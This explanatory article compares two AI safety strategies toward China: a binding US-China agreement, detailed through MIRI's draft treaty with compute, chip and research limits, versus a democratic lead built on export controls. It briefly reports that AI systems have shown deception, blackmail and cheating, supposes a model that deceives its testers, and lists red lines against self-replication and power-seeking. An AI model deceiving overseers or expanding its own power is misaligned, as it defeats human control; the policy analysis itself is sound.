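# Binding agreements with China versus a democratic lead as rival AI safety strategies

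## What are the two strategies, and who holds them?

People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe disagree about what the United States should do about China, the only other country whose companies build AI of nearly the same strength. Supporters of an agreement-first strategy want the two countries to agree to binding limits on advanced AI before either builds it. Supporters of a lead-first strategy want democracies to first gain a clear advantage over China, then slow down or negotiate from that position. The split developed from 2024 onward among people who know each other's arguments well, several of whom had signed the same public warning.

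### Why the problem involves two countries

Developers do not write a modern AI model the way programmers write ordinary software. They train it, adjusting a vast set of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will result. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that AI systems have already shown; Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the worst case humans lose control of a model altogether. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. (US government statements since September 2026 use "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is not what either group means by the word.)

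A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the strongest American models, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China by Anthropic's policy staff, puts the American lead at several months or more and finds no third country with well-funded labs trying to reach the frontier.

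China is short of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. For more than a decade, more compute has meant better models. Compute comes from specialised chips, and American firms design the leading ones. Aaron Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that roughly three factories in the world make these chips' central component. Since 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander put American compute at ten times China's and estimated that this gave America a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than that. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers' talent, but also to gaps in the export controls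 and to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities.

A single US statute could stop every American lab, but it would not reach a lab in Hangzhou. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk (2025) that opponents of US safety legislation are "absolutely correct" that China jumps ahead if America slows itself down. Scher starts from a similar premise, that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, so a ban in one country protects nobody for long. If restraint by one side is not enough, either both sides have to stop, which is the first strategy, or the more careful side has to be so far ahead that it can take its time, which is the second.

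### The agreement-first strategy

A binding agreement here means an international commitment with defined obligations, a way to check compliance and consequences for breach. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, put AI chips under international inspection and restrict research. Scher, who works at MIRI, compares current AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and argues for braking now because nobody knows where the edge is.

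PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for something similar in simpler terms. In a published answer that Alexander quotes, it says it wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs too. Critics often assume that it wants the United States to stop alone.

The physicist Max Tegmark belongs in this group, but in his plan national limits come first and lead to the international agreement. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) proposed that the United States and China each adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, as both already do for medicines and aircraft. The standards would allow the sale of controllable AI tools but not of AI that nobody knows how to control. The two governments would then harmonise their rules and press the rest of the world to follow.

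Chinese and Western scientists have also met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where participants such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have endorsed shared red lines. The limits they have asked for are much milder than those in MIRI's treaty.

### The lead-first strategy

Amodei, Anthropic's policy staff and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, are the best-known advocates of a democratic lead. They want to deny China advanced chips, keep building AI, and use part of the resulting lead to build more carefully. Amodei told Schneider that a country two years ahead, for example, might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

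Besides safety, Amodei's case rests on his fear of what an authoritarian government would do with such systems. He argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove this limit. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, and that if it got far enough ahead it might dominate other countries as well. Someone could share either this fear or the worry about misalignment without sharing the other.

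Advocates of a lead also accept international rules. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else, as it did with the spread of nuclear weapons. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), describes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members, withholds them from adversaries and, ideally, comes to include the whole world. Both strategies therefore end with common rules of some sort, but they differ over what has to happen first and who is in a position to write those rules.

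### How the split developed

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, argued that a safety treaty "seems fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave it behind permanently. In October 2024, Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" called the strategy of seeking a democratic lead the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage, even a temporary one, and offers other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Tegmark replied within days that this would lead to a "suicide race", which both sides would lose if either finished it.

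The debate intensified in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. Amodei told Schneider that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but thought it worth trying. He said people who wanted a pause should above all produce evidence of danger strong enough to persuade two rival superpowers, and he thought they had not done so.

In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, used the statement to divide the community into Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely" on the grounds that someone will build it anyway, and Camp B, which does not want to race. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all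 signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the head of every frontier AI company in the United States, and none signed.

The division between the two strategies has since become somewhat less clear. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". On 14 May Anthropic published *2028*, which contrasts a world where democracies hold a commanding lead with one where China has caught up. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. According to Quartz (2026), the report was written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They thought it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily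 pause frontier development.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposal would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein also notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's analysis. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the proposal as one that could work only if both the United States and China took part. Such an arrangement is close to what the agreement-first group has been asking for, although Anthropic wants the option of a pause and MIRI wants development to stop soon.

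### People who fit neither camp

Tegmark's division reflects a real difference, but it classifies people poorly. He claimed, for instance, that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments to binding safety standards. That was already doubtful in 2025, when Anthropic supported a California law that requires AI companies to disclose their safety procedures. It is now plainly wrong about Amodei, who in June 2026 called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release, modeled on aviation safety.

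Alexander wants America to stay ahead, but he also supports preparing for a possible agreement. He regards chip sales to China as a far bigger threat to America's lead than any safety law. He also favours tags that would let governments track where chips are and what they are doing, partly because a future international pause would need them. In the meantime, the tags would help catch smugglers.

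Several people who replied to Tegmark's post objected to choosing between the two strategies. One wanted to try for global coordination while also preparing for a world without it, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another, who works at OpenAI, opposed the statement on the grounds that a prohibition would push companies or nations into developing AI in secret. Someone could oppose a prohibition for this reason without wanting to win a race.

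A reply titled *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) describes the strategies better. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The two are compatible, since researchers can work on one in case the other fails. Which one a person picks depends largely on how hard they think it is to align AI and to coordinate governments. This seems right for research, but governments have less room to pursue both, because scaling up as fast as possible and cutting off a rival's chips doesn't obviously make that rival readier for a treaty. It therefore makes more sense to use "agreement-first" and "lead-first" as names for an order of steps than for two kinds of people.

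### What both groups accept

Both groups think AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Tegmark writes that his opponents Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and merely predict that they will not lose control of theirs. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but calls it a real risk that is "not trivial to address". Many people reject both positions. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites, as evidence against the alarm, a US unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent and humanity's survival in the three years since the first open letter calling for a pause.

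Chips also matter to both groups. Amodei wants to withhold them from China, while Scher values them because they are expensive physical objects that inspectors can find and count, unlike ideas or computer code.

Neither group wants an even race. Aschenbrenner writes that with a lead of two months instead of two years, the United States would have no margin for safety. Anthropic expects that closely matched labs would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Tegmark, who calls the competition a "suicide race," shares this fear but sees no hope of a comfortable lead.

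### Safety argument or rivalry?

Companies also say "We must beat China" when they want fewer rules. In the safety argument, the purpose of a lead is to give the leading country time to slow down for safety, so the strategy fails if that country never does. Those who want a lead for commercial or national advantage don't need a slowdown, because being ahead is already their goal.

The two kinds of argument also lead to different policies. Alexander points out that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen controls on chip exports. Supporters of such exports say America wins when the world runs on its technology. Amodei compares selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

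Critics have some reason to suspect the motives of those who argue for a democratic lead. When Aschenbrenner published his thesis, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on it, as Lawfare noted. Anthropic wants to cut off chips to the Chinese labs it competes with. A writer in Current Affairs sees little in Amodei's entente beyond good democracies against bad autocracies, and the Fudan centre treats Anthropic's pause proposal as part of a longer effort at political positioning. But Anthropic's position doesn't look like simple salesmanship, because the company has also asked for tests that could keep its own products off the market, and Amodei lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power. Even if these advocates are self-interested, that doesn't settle whether China would stop if America did.

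### Three possible sources of the split

If the two groups share this much, something else must divide them, and there are three main candidates.

One is verification, or how each side checks that the other is keeping to the rules. Anthropic's June report, as Goldstein quotes it, warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centres but admits that a ban on research would be hard to check. If this is the real dispute, more people should support an agreement as inspection technology improves.

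The two sides also disagree about what China's leaders want. Amodei told Schneider that, as he understood it, an American delegation had found little interest in AI safety on the Chinese side. PauseAI expects China to want a treaty if it reliably stops everyone else. Settling this disagreement would require evidence from Beijing.

The last obstacle to a binding agreement is time. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields might be only one or two years away, while the inspection systems of past arms control took decades to build. But a short deadline is also a problem for his strategy of keeping a democratic lead. Scher expects a race against China to leave a couple of months to solve all the remaining safety problems, and he does not think that is enough.

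## What would a binding agreement require of the United States and China?

The most complete answer so far is a fifteen-article draft that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses and accept that neither government is worried enough to sign.

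AI improves when developers use more compute and when researchers find better methods. The draft limits both, because a limit on one alone would let progress continue through the other. Most of the remaining articles are meant to make those limits enforceable.

### Limits on training

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Its limit is lower for post-training, the further training of an existing model. All training of models built before the agreement would count as post-training.

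| Compute used | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Developer needs approval from both US and Chinese inspectors | Developer needs approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer needs approval from both US and Chinese inspectors | No member may allow it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No member may allow it | No member may allow it |

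A developer who needed approval would submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site, and either country could refuse approval. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if the model's abilities worried them. They could also grant exemptions, even above the ceiling, for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

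These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times the ceiling. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by then. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The agreement would therefore do more than freeze the field, since new models would have to be smaller than many that companies already offer. People could keep using the older, larger models, many of which are free to download and so could not be recalled. The cap on post-training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

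### Limits on chips

A limit on training achieves little if somebody can train in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. It measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI developers commonly use. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Scher had earlier described a stricter version with a limit of eight H100s.

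The cluster-size threshold follows from the limits on training. A developer with 16 H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. The rule exempts small users and requires inspection of every site that could quickly exceed the training ceiling.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, and inspectors and cameras would monitor them for forbidden training. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared site, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and track each new AI chip until it reached a declared site.

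These rules would affect the two countries differently. The United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan, along with losses to industry and the risk that inspections leak secrets. China might find foreign chips easier to buy, because the coalition would normally approve sales between members. But sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both governments, and the draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. These restrictions would tend to keep China's chip industry behind, and Beijing seems unlikely to accept that without something substantial in return.

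### Limits on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training models across scattered computers that nobody monitors. Officials would classify this research as either controlled, which scientists could pursue under supervision, or prohibited. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, and each government would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

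Scher and colleagues think the number of people involved is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, probably a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development.

MIRI's earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was stricter. It accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and restricted any research that would make frontier models more capable or efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts such work only where it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to check.

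### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would register chips and update definitions day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

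The treaty published with the book spread power more widely. Its council had 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council could order an inspection by majority vote, so in principle it could have sent inspectors to a Chinese or American site over that country's objection. Scher and colleagues dropped this design because no agreement can work without both countries, and because a small council can change the rules faster.

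A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the other would promise not to obstruct.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its relationship with China would complicate its membership. The draft borrows an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that involves the United States.

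### Countries that stay out

A pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Countries would therefore have strong reasons to join. Members would normally refuse to sell an outsider AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell it other kinds of advanced chips. An outsider could still rent computing power inside the coalition, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Members would get access to chips, and countries that refused to join might face sanctions.

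A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger barrier to withdrawal that they left out of the draft, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

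### Responses to a breach

A government that suspected another of cheating would start by asking for an explanation. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Council for an inspection, and inspectors would have to get access to the site within 24 hours of approval. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

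As a last resort, the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone inside or outside the coalition was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practicable, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

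The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a project had reached that level or that its developers wanted it to.

A member would not need the Council's approval to attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if it kept to its consensus rule, it could hardly condemn either of its founders.

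### How the halt would end

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but do not write them into the articles. Alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend, would need to be a strong field with years of success, and experts would have to agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further with caution. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment.

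The authors think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. A conference would review the agreement every three years. Any amendment would need consensus, so either government could keep the halt in place even if the other thought the problem had been solved.

### Three cases

A hospital that uses an existing model to summarise patient records could keep doing so. If it rents the model from a cloud company, the inspectors would be at the data centre, so the hospital would notice little. If it owns a server with eight H100s, it could keep the server without declaring it. It could also train the model on its own records for about two weeks of continuous use before reaching 10²² FLOP and needing approval. This assumes that the model is safe to run. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were, but they would want controls on use as well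 as training for a model that could do much of the work of AI research by itself.

A university lab would have to be more careful. MIRI notes that 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded lab, so such a lab would fall just outside the hardware rules. It could train a small model for a week without telling anyone. Training for a month would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and an American lab would then need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A student who used a tiny model to test a much cheaper way of training large ones might also break the research rules, even if the training run itself was legal.

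A company planning a frontier model would have to cancel it, since even GPT-4 took more than ten times the permitted compute to train. The company could keep selling its existing models, make modest changes to them with approval, or seek an exemption for a specialised product. It could not move the training run to another member country, because every member would have to forbid it. If its government discovered a secret run, the government would have to stop it and report it. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to stop building ever more capable general-purpose models.

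### Weaker proposals

Many scientists who want international limits have not asked for anything this drastic. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times. At the second meeting, in Beijing, they agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
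- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Governments would register large training runs, and developers would have to show that their models would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

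The Beijing statement limits what a model may do, whereas MIRI's draft limits how much compute may be used to train it. Under the red lines, a company could train a model of any size if it could show the model was safe. It could use AI to help build the next model, as long as humans approved and took part. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and they think governments must act before a dangerous model exists.

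IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued six months later in Venice, also proposes warning levels for dangerous abilities. Before releasing a model above such a level, the developer would have to make a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists that the system's design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve this case before the developer trained the model any further. The statement calls for an international system, in the longer term, to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. This proposal comes closest to MIRI's position, but it would stop particular models on evidence of danger, while MIRI would stop all large training runs now.

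Later meetings raised similar concerns. In Shanghai in July 2025, scientists again called for red lines, and for research into AI that is safe by design, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference. The 2026 London meeting produced a declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous systems, as reported in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

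Neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement proposes a general halt. Some participants may privately want one, but signing these statements does not show that they do. The attendance of eminent Chinese scientists at the dialogues is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a treaty like MIRI's.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is more ambitious than the dialogues but much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to implement such a prohibition, but the statement contains no compute limit or means of enforcement. A signatory could still want companies to keep building frontier models that fall short of superintelligence. MIRI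 would stop them much earlier, because nobody knows at what point development would reach superintelligence.

The conditions for ending the prohibition also differ. The statement requires public support, which is not on MIRI's list, but does not specify which countries' publics must agree. Public support would be difficult to measure in China, where people cannot freely campaign against government policy.

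The two governments have discussed an even milder measure. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the governments agreed in September to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with such steps, including hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only later. But a government could also adopt an alert system because it did not intend to go further.

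### Objections to the design

Scher and colleagues call their own proposed ban on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Officials would interview scientists and keep track of where they worked. They would also have to decide which research to ban, which is difficult because a better way of training a medical model may work equally well for a general one. Scher and colleagues argue that without the ban, better methods would steadily undermine the limits on compute. They add that governments already restrict dangerous knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. Scher admits that American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

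The precedents show that governments can restrict research, but AI research would be harder to restrict. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and private companies do most of the frontier work. Scher also mentions a gentler approach, the US decision in 2014 to pause federal funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. A similar pause would slow AI less because so much of its funding is private.

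The same powers could help an authoritarian government watch its scientists. The authors reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys them, which MIRI considers unlikely with current methods.

The training ceiling could be too low. Dozens of models have exceeded it without causing a catastrophe, and new general-purpose models above it might do a great deal of good. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows at what size the danger begins, and that setting the ceiling too high could be a fatal mistake. They also note that earlier arms agreements set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. This is a reasonable defence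 of a safety margin, but how large a margin would justify losing the benefits of larger models depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

The ceiling could also become too high as methods improve. The technical body could lower it, but a lasting change would need the consent of both governments, and either might delay. This seems the more serious problem. The numbers are based on the models and methods of mid-2025, so negotiators today would have to recalculate them.

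Because the draft leaves the chips intact, a country that decided to break the agreement could start a large training run quickly. If every country had destroyed its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this option but judged that the benefits of continuing to use AI were worth the extra risk, provided that inspections worked.

Enforcing an agreement could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that governments that understood the danger would be willing to attack a rogue project whether or not a treaty mentioned such attacks. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think clear rules would deter cheating and give governments other options before attacking.

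But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. If China bombed a data centre in Virginia, the American promise not to retaliate would probably do little to prevent retaliation. The Council would not help much either, since each country could veto action against itself. The threat of force is more believable against a small country than between the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because they think a superintelligence built by anyone would be about as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. People who think the danger is much smaller have good reason to reject this part of the draft, even if they want the two countries to agree on limits.

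## How is a democratic lead supposed to make AI safer?

A democratic lead, unlike a treaty such as MIRI's, would not need China's signature. The case for a lead rests on four claims: that developers in a close race can't take the time to be careful, that a dictatorship with very capable AI would be a catastrophe even if the AI obeyed every order, that compute largely determines who leads, and that export controls can keep China short of compute.

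In January 2026, Amodei argued that denying chips and chip-making machines to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer. They could then build powerful AI more carefully while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

### Why an even race is dangerous

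Suppose a company finds that its new model deceives its testers, and that a fix will take three months. By making the fix, the company would lose first place to a rival two months behind, but only a sixth of its lead over a rival 18 months behind. The managers might care equally about safety in both cases, but they give up far more by being cautious when the race is close.

Both groups accept this much, but the reasoning applies to any rival, Chinese or not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put the same pressure on one another, and a lead over China would not relieve it.

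### Why it matters who leads

Amodei writes that powerful AI could give a dictator drone armies that need no soldiers, surveillance that reads everybody's messages and picks out the disloyal, and propaganda that adapts to each person over years. It could also give the dictator better military and political advice than any human could.

Amodei considers reasons to hope that other countries could resist. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack, but powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them, and a takeover by propaganda might never present a clear moment to use nuclear weapons. Defences might keep pace with new weapons, but only if the defender had comparable AI. Even a stable balance of power could leave each autocracy free to repress its own people, with little chance that they could ever overthrow it. In June he suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like an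 army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Anthropic cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an example. The model can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to it. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can be valuable in espionage, but much weaker evidence for the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which depends on abilities that no model has yet shown.

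The fear of a Chinese victory gives democracies a reason to get ahead, but it also weakens the safety argument by giving them a reason not to slow down once they are ahead. The more someone fears the Chinese government, the more of the lead they will want to keep. Amodei admits that careful development is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

### Why chips are the main tool

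Talent, data and better methods all help produce a strong model. China has plenty of talent and more than enough electricity. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate committee that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Chhabra, who leads national security work at Anthropic, said that China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

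Critics of export controls reply that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic accepts that they have found some, but argues that finding them requires compute, because researchers have to run many experiments to learn what works. As AI takes over more of the research, the side with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers. On this view, a lead in chips also produces a lead in methods.

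China cannot easily make up the shortage at home. Export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and it struggles to produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Chhabra gave a more extreme comparison, in which the best American chips were four times as capable as China's and American firms made perhaps a hundred times as many. That implies a gap of 400 to one, whereas the Huawei figure for 2026 implies 25 to one. Given Anthropic's commercial interest, the smaller number is safer to use, though it is still a very large gap.

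The US government has not always followed Anthropic's advice. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to resist sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation older than the company's best. Within a week President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Some supporters of sales hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Amodei thinks that is impossible because China is determined to build its own chip industry. In the meantime, he argues, imports would only help China's AI companies.

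For the same reason, he does not expect the controls to work for long. In a footnote he writes that they could gain a few years at most before China makes its own chips. He thinks that is enough, because he expects somebody to build powerful AI in those years.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and democracies write the rules for it. Anthropic also expects this position to give Washington leverage over Beijing.

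In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China still gains an advantage because its government puts these slightly weaker models to use faster in the army, the economy and cyberattacks. Chinese companies also sell cheap data centres abroad. They can spare their own older chips for export because American chips, some bought under licence, meet part of the demand at home.

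Anthropic asks policymakers for three things:

- to close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, rented data centres abroad and sales of chip-making equipment
- to punish distillation, make its illegality clear in law and help American labs share information about it
- to promote American chips and models around the world

The paper gives no probabilities for its two scenarios and leaves out other possibilities, such as the United States keeping roughly its present lead or both countries slowing down. The worse scenario also follows from Washington's failure to do what Anthropic recommends, so the contrast makes the recommendations look more decisive than they might be.

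A month later Amodei described how an American lead could become a shared one. Besides sharing chips, members of his coalition of democracies would defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules and promise not to use AI for mass repression. They might also approve new medicines jointly, so that members benefited sooner. Each country would keep control of its own affairs. Countries less obviously aligned could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and the growing benefits of membership are supposed to attract them.

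### How large the lead is now

The most careful recent estimate of the American lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers across 16 benchmarks and 35 models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

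DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. This differed from CAISI's estimate because of the choice of tests. V4 scored 97 per cent on a maths competition, close to the 100 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a set of hard hacking challenges it scored 32 per cent to GPT-5.5's 71. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. Although CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on.

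It also fits the longer record. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Some of that variation comes from how the gap is measured. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. Matching it with the next weaker American model overstates the gap, and matching it with the next stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines, as CAISI did.

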